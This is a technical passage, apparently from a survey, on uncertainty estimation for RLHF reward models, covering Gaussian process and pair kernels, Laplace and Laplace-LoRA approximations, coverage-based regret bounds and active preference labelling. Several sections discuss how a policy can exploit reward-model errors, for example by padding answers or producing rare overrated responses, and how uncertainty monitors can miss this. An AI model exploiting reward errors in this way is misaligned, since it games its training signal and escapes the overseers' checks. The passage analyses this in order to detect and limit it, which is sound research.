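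For a fixed kernel, P does not depend on the labels. But training a reward model adjusts the embedding to fit the labels, so the kernel, and therefore P, depends on them. A team that retrains the whole reward model on new comparisons has to re-embed the old data as well and rebuild A.

### Comparisons determine only differences

The five steps assume that annotators scored every training response, but annotators only say which of two responses they prefer. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* that each prompt's scores can therefore have their own unknown constant, rather than one shared across all prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

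The thing that a comparison measures, noisily, is the difference r(a) − r(b) between two responses. If r is a Gaussian process with kernel k, these differences are jointly Gaussian too, and the covariance between one difference and another is

k₂((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′) + k(b, b′).

This pair kernel, k₂, is large when a resembles a′ and b resembles b′, and reversing the order of one pair reverses the kernel's sign. All the earlier formulas work with k₂ in place of k and pairs in place of single inputs.

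With the squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 1 from the previous section, if a judge could report r(1) − r(0) exactly, the standard deviation of r(2) − r(0) would fall from 1.32 to 0.88. The average of r(0) and r(1) would keep its prior standard deviation of 0.90 however many times the comparison was repeated, because the sum of two equally uncertain scores is uncorrelated with their difference.

For the linear kernel, the four terms reduce to a single product, (z_a − z_b)ᵀ(z_a′ − z_b′), so the procedure is the same except that embedding differences replace embeddings. With Δ = z⁺ − z⁻ for each training pair, A becomes λI + Σ ΔΔᵀ. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of Δ but does not change ΔΔᵀ.

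The new input should also be a difference. A natural choice is z − z₀, where z₀ is the embedding of a reference response to the same prompt, perhaps one from the starting policy. Then u measures the uncertainty in the reward gain over the reference, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two embeddings share because of the prompt.

### How much information a comparison carries

The Gaussian formula assumes numerical labels with constant noise. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, whose probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the posterior over θ is not Gaussian. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable θ, expands the logarithm of the posterior to second order around that point, and uses the Gaussian with the same peak and curvature. With a prior in which each weight has mean 0 and variance 1/λ, the curvature, or Hessian, that *RewardUQ*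 gives is

H = λI + Σ σ′(m)ΔΔᵀ,

where m = θᵀΔ is the margin, the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The posterior standard deviation follows by using H in place of A. The weight σ′(m) equals σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and a comparison with weight w counts for as much as a numerical label on the difference with noise variance 1/w.

| Margin | Predicted chance of this outcome | Weight σ′(m) | Equivalent noise variance |
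| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |

Lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of a reward gap, since margins of 5 and 6 predict almost the same choices.

Many implementations set every weight to 1. *RewardUQ* does so, following work by Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) on active learning, where an algorithm keeps choosing new pairs for annotators to label. Each batch of labels changes θ, and with it every margin and weight, so the whole weighted sum would need recomputing. With the weights fixed at 1, each new pair just adds one term to the sum.

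Dropping the weights makes u too small and changes how directions rank by uncertainty. No weight exceeds 0.25, so the unweighted matrix overstates the evidence at least fourfold, and in well-covered directions u is at most about half the Laplace standard deviation. A single multiplier can roughly correct the size of u but not the ranking. Suppose λ = 1 and two directions each have 100 comparisons with differences of length 1, but the margins are 0 in one direction and 5 in the other. The unweighted u is 0.10 for both directions. With weights, it is 0.20 for the direction with margins of 0 and 0.78 for the direction with margins of 5.

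There is little reason to drop the weights when monitoring a policy, because the reward model stays fixed during the run and computing them takes one pass over the training pairs. The weights are still imperfect, because a reward model that has overfitted its training pairs exaggerates their margins, which makes the weights too small.

It is also easy to scale λ wrongly in the Hessian. If training minimises the *average* loss over n pairs plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², multiplying the objective by n gives a summed loss whose Hessian contains nλI, not λI. *RewardUQ* writes the average loss in its training objective and a sum in its Hessian, with the same λ in both. For a dataset of 62,000 pairs, this mismatch changes the prior variance by a factor of 62,000, which matters most in the directions where data are missing.

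### Summing embeddings or summing differences

Zhang and colleagues don't use differences. Their matrix adds up the embeddings of all the responses, chosen and rejected alike, whereas *RewardUQ* sums over differences:

A_sum = λI + Σ (z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ)

A_diff = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The two agree closely in some directions but differ by a factor of 50 or more in others. Neither paper works through a numerical example, so this one is invented and uses two-dimensional embeddings. In each of 100 pairs, the chosen response has embedding (5, 1) and the rejected one has (5, 0). With λ = 1, A_sum has rows (5001, 500) and (500, 101), while A_diff is diagonal with entries 1 and 101.

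| Direction | u from A_sum | u from A_diff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Every response in the data has a large first coordinate, so A_sum gives low uncertainty in the direction (1, 0). But the two responses in each pair have the same first coordinate, so the comparisons don't show whether a larger value is better or worse, and A_diff leaves the uncertainty at its prior value of 1. Suppose the first coordinate were length, and annotators had only compared answers of equal length. The data would contain many long answers but no evidence about whether length is desirable. A policy that learned to pad its answers would move along (1, 0), and the uncertainty reported by a monitor built on A_sum would barely rise.

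The reason is visible in the algebra. For each pair,

z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ = ½(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + ½(z⁺ + z⁻)(z⁺ + z⁻)ᵀ.

The term with the minus signs is half the information that the comparison provides. The term with the plus signs would be information about the average reward of the two responses, which comparisons don't provide.

A_sum still measures whether a response looks like anything in the dataset. The identity also implies that u from A_sum is at most √2 times u from A_diff for the same vector and λ, so a high reading from A_sum implies a fairly high one from A_diff. A low reading from A_sum is not very informative, which matters because low readings would lead a team to trust the reward.

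Using A_diff does not fully solve the problem if u is still evaluated on a single embedding. *RewardUQ* builds its matrix from differences but evaluates u on individual responses. In the invented example, that gives u = 5.0 for both (5, 1) and (5, 0), almost all of it from the shared first coordinate. To bound the probability that one response beats the other, *RewardUQ* combines the upper limit for one with the lower limit for the other. This adds the two widths, giving 10.0 (times a scaling factor), whereas evaluating u on the difference, (0, 1), gives 0.10. The uncertainty the two responses share should cancel, but adding the widths counts it twice.

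### A bound for very wide networks

Zhang and colleagues justify their formula with a theorem, their Theorem 3.1. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights. In the infinitely wide limit, under the usual conditions, it stays constant during training, and the network then behaves like a linear model. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

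|r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ b√(zᵀA_sum⁻¹z) + constant,

where r* is the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and b depends on the data and grows as δ shrinks.

The proof has three steps.

1. Under the width assumption, the true reward is zᵀθ* plus a leftover term, where θ* is the ideal last layer. The leftover comes from changes in the earlier layers' weights, and the researchers bound it by a constant.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned θ lies close to θ*, in the sense that √((θ − θ*)ᵀA_sum(θ − θ*)) ≤ b.
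3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |zᵀ(θ − θ*)| ≤ b√(zᵀA_sum⁻¹z).

The last step repeats the power function argument, with b in place of the RKHS norm and u in place of P. Zhang and colleagues tune b² as a hyperparameter instead of calculating b, because they found the right confidence level hard to choose in advance. In practice, therefore, the theorem supports the form of the uncertainty but not its size.

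Zhang and colleagues drop the leftover constant when they compare responses, on the grounds that it is the same for all of them. But only the *bound* on the leftover is the same. The leftover itself can vary between responses, and it could well be largest for strange ones, where the embedding is least suitable. Real reward models also have finite width, and fine-tuning changes their embeddings considerably, which is a large part of why people fine-tune. The researchers respond that earlier work on language models made similar assumptions with good results, which is somewhat reassuring but isn't evidence about this bound.

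Step 2 has a more specific problem. The proof controls the distance between θ and θ* through a sum over pairs, where each term is an embedding multiplied by the difference between two predicted probabilities. Because the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 1, the embeddings enter the sum only as z⁺ − z⁻. In the invented example, the sum therefore doesn't depend on the first coordinate of θ. If two weight vectors differ only in that coordinate, by 1, the sum is zero, but their distance under A_sum is √5001, or about 71, so the inequality in step 2 fails. Replacing A_sum with A_diff fixes this, with an allowance for λ, but the result then bounds errors in reward differences. Comparisons alone can't give a bound on the absolute score.

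### Gaussian processes fitted directly to comparisons

Gaussian processes on comparisons are older than neural reward models. Chu and Ghahramani proposed the standard model in 2005, and *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) restates it. Each item has a hidden value f, drawn from a Gaussian process over the item's features. The judge perceives each value with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² and picks the item that seems better, so

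P(a preferred to b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b))/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its curve is close to the Bradley-Terry one after rescaling. The kernel can be nonlinear, so the reward can bend in ways that no linear function of the features could.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses this model to teach a robot arm a variant of mini-golf. The reward differs among eight targets. A person watches two shots and says which was better. The Gaussian process needs only two features, the speed and angle of the shot, whereas a linear reward would need several hand-made ones, such as the distance to each target.

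Their kernel also shows one way to deal with the unknown constant. They set the reward at an arbitrary point to zero and condition a squared-exponential kernel on that exact value, which subtracts the part of the covariance that the point explains. One such anchor point is enough for the robot because any two shots can be compared. With a language model, each comparison stays within one prompt, so a single anchor point can't fix the separate constants of all the prompts.

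The posterior again has no exact formula, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. Rearranging their covariance formula gives the noisy posterior variance with the pair kernel, with K₂ + D in place of K + σ²I. Here K₂ contains k₂ for all pairs of training comparisons, and D is diagonal, with an entry of 1/w for a comparison of weight w. With a linear kernel and logistic probabilities, this is the Bayesian linear head.

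The main objection to using a Gaussian process is the amount of computation it needs. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features for computational reasons, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compared a preference Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel to a neural reward model with a last-layer Laplace approximation. The task was to optimise a standard mathematical test function using only comparisons. In two dimensions, the Gaussian process got through an average of 850 comparisons within the ten-hour limit. In ten dimensions it ran out of memory after 650, while the neural model completed all 4,000. These figures are for a loop that refits the model as comparisons arrive, rather than a single fit. A kernel matrix for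 650 comparisons takes only a few megabytes, or about 14 if it has a row for every item, so the memory failure probably came from the implementation around it. Sparse approximations can also handle much larger datasets. The 2018 work on convincing arguments scaled its Gaussian process to tens of thousands of arguments and pairwise labels.

### Letting more of the network vary

Last-layer uncertainty treats the embedding as known. A full Bayesian treatment would let every weight vary, but the Hessian over 70 million weights has about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Cercola and colleagues therefore compute only last-layer uncertainty in their language experiments. Their reward model uses Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and its head has about 512 parameters, so the exact Hessian over the head is tiny.

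*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) uses Laplace-LoRA. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each original weight matrix and learning a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Laplace-LoRA treats only these corrections as uncertain.

1. Fine-tune the reward model with LoRA in the ordinary way, and take the result as the most probable set of LoRA weights, φ̂.
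2. Compute the Hessian of the negative log posterior at φ̂ and invert it, which gives a covariance matrix Σ for the LoRA weights.
3. Approximate the score as linear in those weights near φ̂: r(x, y) ≈ r̂(x, y) + Jᵀ(φ − φ̂), where J is the gradient of the score for that prompt and response.
4. The score then has a Gaussian distribution with mean r̂(x, y) and variance JᵀΣJ.

The variance has the same form as u², with a gradient in place of the embedding. If only the last layer could vary, J would equal z and the method would reduce to last-layer uncertainty. The kernel is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the LoRA weights, in effect a neural tangent kernel for the part of the network that fine-tuning changed. The variance therefore includes some uncertainty about the features, which u leaves out, but it only covers small changes because of the linear approximation in step 3.

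Yang and colleagues computed this variance for a proxy with 70 million parameters. Larger models require an approximation of Σ, because a rank-8 LoRA correction to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, and their full covariance matrix would take 34 gigabytes in double precision. Yang and colleagues also compute the variance for one response at a time, so the part shared by two responses doesn't cancel. Subtracting the two responses' gradients before applying Σ would fix this, just as subtracting their embeddings does for the last layer.

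### What each kernel does far from the data

A linear kernel seems better at measuring how far a policy has moved, because u grows in proportion to z while a stationary kernel's standard deviation levels off. Two things weaken this advantage.

Many language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, which keeps the length of z within a fixed range. Since u can't exceed ‖z‖/√λ, u is bounded in practice too.

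The more serious weakness is in the well-covered directions. Suppose 100 training differences all equal (1, 0) and λ = 1. Then u is 0.995 at (10, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so a point ten times further out than any comparison, along a familiar direction, gets a slightly lower u than one step in an untested direction. This is right if the true reward is linear in the embedding. But if people like somewhat longer answers and dislike very long ones, a linear model fitted to short answers will extrapolate the trend with far too much confidence. With a Matérn kernel, u would be high at (10, 0).

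| Method | Similarity of two inputs | Matrix needed | Far from the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer uncertainty | Inner product of embeddings | d × d | Grows with distance, slowly in well-covered directions |
| Laplace-LoRA | Inner product of gradients over LoRA weights | One row per LoRA weight, usually approximated | Depends on how the gradient changes; no fixed ceiling |
| Gaussian process with a stationary kernel | Falls with the distance between inputs | One row per comparison, if exact | Levels off at the prior value |

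### Nonlinear Gaussian processes at language model scale

No published work seems to use an exact Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel as the reward model for a large language model. The nearest example is *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), which puts a Gaussian process head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains it on 6,766 preference pairs. The head uses SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which approximates a squared-exponential kernel with a fixed number of random features. This kernel is nonlinear, but the Gaussian process is approximate, and the model judges pairs of responses directly instead of scoring each response.

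Other recent work uses Gaussian processes with language models for different purposes. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) fits one to a user's pairwise choices, with whole language models as inputs, to find the model the user likes best. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts a squared-exponential kernel on prompt embeddings, showing that such a kernel can run inside an RL training loop, but uses it to predict how often the policy will solve each prompt rather than how good a response is.

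Computing power doesn't explain the gap. On frozen embeddings, the matrix K₂ would take 0.37 gigabytes for 6,766 comparisons and 31 gigabytes for 62,000, which fits on one large accelerator. With 62,000 comparisons, computing the variance of a new response would take about 4 billion multiplications, fewer than passing one token through an 8-billion-parameter model. A better reason for caution is that the variance of a Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel would describe errors in its own predictions, not in the reward model's score. That score is linear in z, and the linear kernel describes uncertainty about the same kind of function. A team could instead optimise the policy against the Gaussian process mean, or fit the Gaussian process to the neural score's errors, but either way it would have to choose a length scale for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

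## What changes when the training data were not chosen by the modeller

Interpolation theory gives its strongest results when the modeller chooses where to measure. An engineer approximating a computationally demanding simulation can run it at any input, and it makes sense to run it where the approximation could be most wrong. P-greedy selection chooses its points this way.

1. Start with no points, so that P(x)² = k(x, x) everywhere.
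2. Find the input at which P is largest.
3. Measure the function there and add the input to the training set.
4. Update P and return to step 2.

P does not depend on the labels, so the modeller can work out all the inputs before measuring anything. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, with the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and ℓ = 1, P is the same everywhere at first, so any input can come first. Starting from 0, the rule gives 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.75, and each later point halves one of the widest gaps. After 11 points, the largest P in the interval is 0.25, compared with 0.22 for 11 evenly spaced points.

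The greedy rule looks only one step ahead, but Santin, Wittwar and Haasdonk (2018) explain in *Greedy regularized kernel interpolation* that n greedily chosen points shrink the largest P at the same rate as n optimally placed points, up to a constant factor. They extend the rule to noisy labels by applying it to the enlarged kernel discussed earlier. That version never picks the same input twice, which suits simulations better than human labelling, where a second opinion on the same pair can be worth paying for. Choosing points by √V instead of the enlarged kernel's power function would allow repeats.

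The rule can also pick a small subset from a large fixed dataset, which is usually what the developer of a reward model has. It then drops redundant points but can't add any that the dataset lacks.

### Where preference data come from

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual procedure, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. Prompts come from an existing dataset, existing models generate K responses to each, and a person ranks the responses. Nobody selects the prompts or responses to make P small. The prompts reflect what users happened to ask, the responses reflect what an earlier policy tended to write, and a product team or data vendor may decide which pairs annotators see. The embedding differences therefore lie mostly in directions in which the earlier policy's samples varied. For example,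 if that policy never wrote a 3,000-word answer, the data contain no comparisons involving one.

Rankings also make a dataset look larger than it is. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but their embedding differences span at most eight directions, because each is a linear combination of the eight differences between one response and the others. The 36 outcomes are also not independent. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs still gives a consistent estimate, but with a larger asymptotic variance than fitting the rankings directly. Their variance formula implies that when all K responses are equally good, the true variance of the pairwise fit is (K + 1)/3 times the value that its Hessian gives. In that case, with K = 9, a monitor that treats the 36 comparisons as independent would make u too small by a factor of 1.8.

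### Eleven labels in two arrangements

The table gives P at x = 0.75 for the same Matérn kernel and exact labels.

| Training inputs | P(0.75) |
| --- | --- |
| 11 points, evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.22 |
| 11 points, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.2 | 0.82 |
| The cluster plus 1,000 more points inside it | 0.82 |
| The cluster plus one point at 0.8 | 0.30 |

As in the earlier Matérn example, adding labels inside the cluster does not reduce the uncertainty at 0.75, but a single label at 0.8 removes most of it.

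A large P shows that a team should distrust the score in a gap in the training data, but not whether the score is too high or too low. With the clustered data, the prediction at 0.75 is 0.58 times the label at 0.2, whatever the other ten labels are. A function of norm 1 could raise or lower the true reward there by 0.82 without changing any label.

A monitor based on the squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale would not detect the hole, because the bound of Karvonen and Oates shows that P is at most 0.01 throughout the interval for both arrangements.

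### Which guarantees survive

The noise-free bound, |f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·P(x), holds for any set of distinct training inputs, because its proof does not depend on how they were chosen. It would hold even if an adversary who had seen the whole reward function chose the inputs, although P would be large wherever the adversary left a gap. It also holds for f-greedy, a rule Santin and colleagues describe, in which the next input is the point where the current fit has the largest error, so each choice depends on the function's values.

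Noisy labels need more care, because the usual confidence widths rely on errors cancelling out. Suppose a response has a true value of 0 and each label adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A team labels the response once. If the label is positive, they label it again and average the two; otherwise they stop. Every label is unbiased, but the expected estimate is −0.20, because averaging in a second label tends to shrink positive errors, and the team never does this for negative ones.

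Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning and labelling can have a similar effect. If a style is underrated by chance in its first comparisons, the next policy produces it less often, so annotators seldom see it again and the underestimate persists. An overestimated style becomes more common and gets new labels that correct the error. This somewhat limits over-optimisation, which exploits overestimates, but the correction stops when labelling stops. The last policy is therefore always optimised against a reward model that receives no further correction.

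The standard tool for data of this kind is the self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), from the theory of linear bandits. Suppose that each label is numerical and equals Δᵀθ* plus noise, where Δ is the embedding difference in the query, and that A = λI + Σ ΔΔᵀ as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, after every label and for every difference z at once,

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ [σ√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det A/λᵈ)) + √λ·‖θ*‖]·u(z).

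The condition is that, given the current query and all earlier queries and labels, the noise in the next label has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The choice of query may depend in any way on those earlier queries and labels.

The width is still a multiple of u, but the multiplier changes. The following figures assume 4,096 dimensions, 62,000 differences of length at most 1, λ = σ = 1 and 95% confidence, and they omit the ‖θ*‖ term.

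| What the bound has to cover | Multiplier of u |
| --- | --- |
| One difference picked in advance, fixed queries | 2 |
| Every difference at once, fixed queries | 65 |
| Every difference at once, queries that depend on earlier labels | up to 107 |

Most of the increase comes from making the bound cover every difference at once. A policy searches for high scores after the reward model is trained, so the multiplier of 2 wouldn't apply even if the modeller had chosen every comparison. Adaptive collection adds at most about two-thirds to a bound that was already very loose.

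*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for comparisons with Bradley-Terry labels. It measures the error in θ̂ with the weighted Hessian H instead of A. Its multiplier grows roughly as √(d log t) after t queries, compared with √d in the corresponding result of Zhu and colleagues for queries fixed in advance.

The Gaussian process posterior needs no correction for adaptive queries if its prior and noise model are right, for the same reason it needs none when a policy searches for high predictions. This reasoning no longer holds if someone discards labels after seeing them.

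### When the label decides what stays in the dataset

Suppose annotators split evenly between longer and shorter answers on 10,000 pairs, so the true reward gap in that direction is 0. A quality filter then discards half of the comparisons that the shorter answer won, perhaps because hurried annotators tend to pick short answers. The remaining 7,500 comparisons favour the longer answer by two to one, so the fitted gap is log 2, or 0.69. If the differences have length 1 and λ = 1, the weighted u in this direction is 0.024. The true gap is therefore 28 standard deviations from the estimate, in a direction that any monitor would classify as well covered.

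If a filter keeps a win for response a with probability q_a and a win for response b with probability q_b, it adds log(q_a/q_b) to the fitted gap. More data reduce u but do not change this error.

Some filters of this sort are less harmful. If a vendor keeps only the pairs on which three independent annotators agree, the odds of each preference are cubed, so every reward gap triples. The ranking of responses stays correct, but tripling the reward affects the policy in the same way as cutting the KL penalty weight β to a third of its value, so the policy moves further from its starting point than the team intended.

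Filters that use only the prompts and responses don't distort the labels. If a vendor removes every medical prompt, u can be large on medical prompts because the dataset contains none.

Annotator bias, such as extra credit for confident wording, has the same effect as filtering on outcomes, and u goes to zero around the wrong answer. The guarantees in this section then apply to the reward the annotators expressed, which may differ from the reward the developers wanted.

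### Coverage and the regret of a pessimistic policy

Preference data are never going to make u small everywhere. Zhu and colleagues show that they don't have to, at least for a policy that optimises a pessimistic estimate of the reward. They assume that the true reward is linear in a fixed embedding and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For a policy π, let z̄(π) be the average embedding of its responses over all prompts, minus a reference vector v. The pessimistic value of the policy is the lowest average reward that any plausible weight vector gives it:

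J_low(π) = θ̂ᵀz̄(π) − b·u(z̄(π)),

where b is the radius of the confidence region around the fitted weights θ̂. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises J_low, π* a target policy such as the best one, and J(π) the true average reward, also measured relative to v. The regret of π̂ is its shortfall, J(π*) − J(π̂). In the notation used here, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²)·u(z̄(π*)).

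Here C is a constant, B limits the norm of the true weights, L limits the length of an embedding, and γ = σ′(LB). The proof splits the regret into three parts:

[J(π*) − J_low(π*)] + [J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The last part is at most zero because J_low underestimates the true value, and the middle part is at most zero because π̂ maximises J_low. That leaves the first part, which is at most 2b·u(z̄(π*)).

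So the uncertainty at the responses that π̂ produces drops out of the bound, leaving only the uncertainty at the target policy. This is why the guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the training comparisons span the directions that a policy will reach. The theorem holds for any target policy, not only the best one, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee is weak if the data cover no good policy.

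The total number of comparisons can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose λ = 1 and a dataset has 10,000 comparisons with difference (1, 0) and 10 with difference (0, 1). At a target halfway between these directions, (0.71, 0.71), u is 0.213. Adding another 10,000 comparisons of the common kind leaves u at 0.213, while adding 10 more of the rare kind reduces it to 0.154.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for any method, there is a problem with the same limit on the target's coverage where regret is at least a constant times √d·u. The upper bound matches this in d and u, so no algorithm can improve on that dependence in the worst case. However, the upper bound is very loose. With LB = 5, 1/γ is 150, so in 4,096 dimensions the bound multiplies u by about 9,600, even before the constant C. The theorem therefore identifies u as the quantity to monitor, but it can't be used to calculate a realistic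 error.

The theorem also concerns the *average* embedding. If a policy moves by (0, 1) on half of the prompts and by (0, −1) on the other half, the average movement is zero and so is u(z̄). This is correct for average reward, because an error in the second weight raises the reward on one half and lowers it equally on the other. But a monitor meant to catch bad individual responses has to compute u for each response.

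Without pessimism, the last of the three parts can be positive. It becomes the reward model's error on the responses the optimiser selected, often because that error was large. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons n, whereas the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as 1/√n.

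In an invented example, response A has a true gain of 0.5 over a reference, and thousands of comparisons have established it. Response B is worse than the reference by 1 and appears in a single comparison, which it has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood gain for B is as large as the model allows, so the policy chooses B and loses 1.5 relative to A. The expected regret is 0.40, and further comparisons of A do not reduce it. The pessimistic policy chooses A, because the lower estimate for B is still very low after one lucky win.

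Das and colleagues prove a similar result for prompts. In their example, the embedding of the better response minus that of the worse one is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). A team that samples far fewer prompts than exist will almost certainly miss that one, and the fitted reward will then score its worse response higher. With 100 comparisons and λ = 1, the unweighted u is 0.10 for the ordinary prompts and 0.87 for the missing one, so computing u would have revealed the problem.

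However, they measure regret by the worst case over prompts, which makes uniform sampling look worse than it usually is. With 10,001 prompts, their construction gives a regret of 9.2 on the missing prompt but less than 0.001 on average. The average is the better guide for an ordinary chatbot, unless a mistake on the rare prompt would be dangerous.

### Low error on the data and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) shows that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently small expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises the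 policy for moving away from its starting point.

Suppose a certain kind of response makes up one in 100,000 of the starting policy's outputs, and the reward model scores it 10 points too high. This adds 0.0001 to the average error. A dataset of 62,000 comparisons, each with two responses, would contain about one such response, and a held-out set of 1,000 comparisons would almost certainly contain none. If a policy produces only this kind of response, the reward model scores every output 10 points too high. The policy's KL divergence from the starting policy can be as low as log 100,000, or 11.5 nats, which is not much more than the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-N alone.

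Held-out error weights each response by how often it appears in the data, but optimisation changes how often each response occurs. The last-layer uncertainty u is calculated separately for each response. If the rare responses have a direction of their own in the embedding, u stays near its prior value for them, regardless of the held-out accuracy.

The two theoretical results are consistent. Low error on the data does not guarantee a good policy because it does not determine where the policy will go. Zhu and colleagues' bound includes the target policy through u(z̄(π*)), and it requires pessimism to keep the learned policy from exploiting errors elsewhere.

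### Buying labels where u is large

A team that can still pay annotators can choose some of its training data. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare the pair of responses whose embedding difference has the largest u, and Das and colleagues turn this rule into a full algorithm. With all the weights set to 1, the rule is P-greedy selection for the linear pair kernel with noisy labels.

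1. Start with a pool of prompts, each with two responses already written, and set A = λI.
2. Compute u = √(ΔᵀA⁻¹Δ) for every pair in the pool.
3. Send the B pairs with the largest u to annotators.
4. Update the reward model with the new labels and add each ΔΔᵀ to A.
5. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out, then train the policy with PPO.

The theoretical version uses the weighted Hessian and picks one pair at a time. Its worst-case regret over prompts shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

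The practical version doesn't update A between picks within a batch, so if the pool contains many near-copies of one uncertain pair, it can fill the whole batch with them. This is easy to fix because updating A doesn't require labels. A team can add each ΔΔᵀ as soon as it picks the pair, recompute u, and send the batch to annotators only when it is complete.

Their first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. The algorithm chose 250 pairs (5%) from a pool of 5,000, and a reward model trained on them was more accurate on held-out pairs than one trained on 2,000 random pairs (40%). A policy trained with 10% of the pool, chosen by the algorithm, also beat one trained with a random 40%, by 60 to 40.

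The second experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and a public set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true rewards. With 2,000 labels each, the algorithm's policy again won by 60 to 40. But the researchers had built the pool of 8,000 pairs so that more than half had small reward gaps, and they say random sampling is more likely to do badly there. The labels in both experiments also came from models, so they contained none of the bias that human annotators might add. Because the algorithm chose from existing pairs, it couldn't select any response that the earlier policy hadn't written.

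Cercola and colleagues remove this last restriction by letting the current policy generate new candidates. For each prompt, their method draws one plausible reward function from the last-layer posterior and takes the candidate that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival, either the one whose comparison with the first candidate is most uncertain or one that is likely to be strong, and a parameter mixes the two criteria. A separate reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs, and the researchers measured accuracy on unseen pairs.

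| How the method picks the pair | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most uncertain rival | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| Equal mix | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Strong rival only | 0.593 | 0.635 |
| Two random responses | 0.561 | 0.549 |

All three active rules beat choosing pairs at random, and the largest gain came from the rule that gives no weight to the rival's uncertainty. However, these results come from one run with 1,000 test pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.015, and two of the four methods did worse with more data. The results are therefore weak evidence for how the three active rules rank.

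Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration helps less once the model has enough data. Coverage theory offers another explanation. P-greedy selection is designed to reduce the largest uncertainty anywhere in the embedding space. When that space has thousands of dimensions, many uncertain directions belong to responses that no sensible policy would produce. Comparing two strong candidates instead lowers u near the target policy, where the regret bound requires it to be low.

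*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead proposes asking about near-ties, pairs with a small difference in reward, because their outcomes are the most ambiguous, and it proves a bound on the number of labels needed. Under the Laplace approximation, a new comparison's contribution depends on the product σ′(m)·u², where m is the predicted margin and u comes from the weighted Hessian. The near-tie rule considers only m, and the largest-u rule considers only u.

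| Pair | Predicted margin | u | σ′(m)·u² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 0.027 |

The largest-u rule would choose the third pair, which is the least informative by this calculation. But the predicted margin is unreliable when u is large. If the predicted margin is 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the true margin could easily be 2, which would make the comparison much more informative than the table indicates. The third pair may be the best one to label for catching over-optimisation if the policy has started to produce its predicted winner, because annotators should check high predicted rewards that have little evidence behind them.

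## Testing the kernel and the calibration before relying on the signal

The error bound at x is the power function P(x) multiplied by the RKHS norm of the true reward, which is unknown. P(x) depends on the kernel, which in a neural reward model comes from a learned embedding. A team can test much of this before optimising a policy, but each test misses some kinds of failure.

### Labels give a lower limit on the norm

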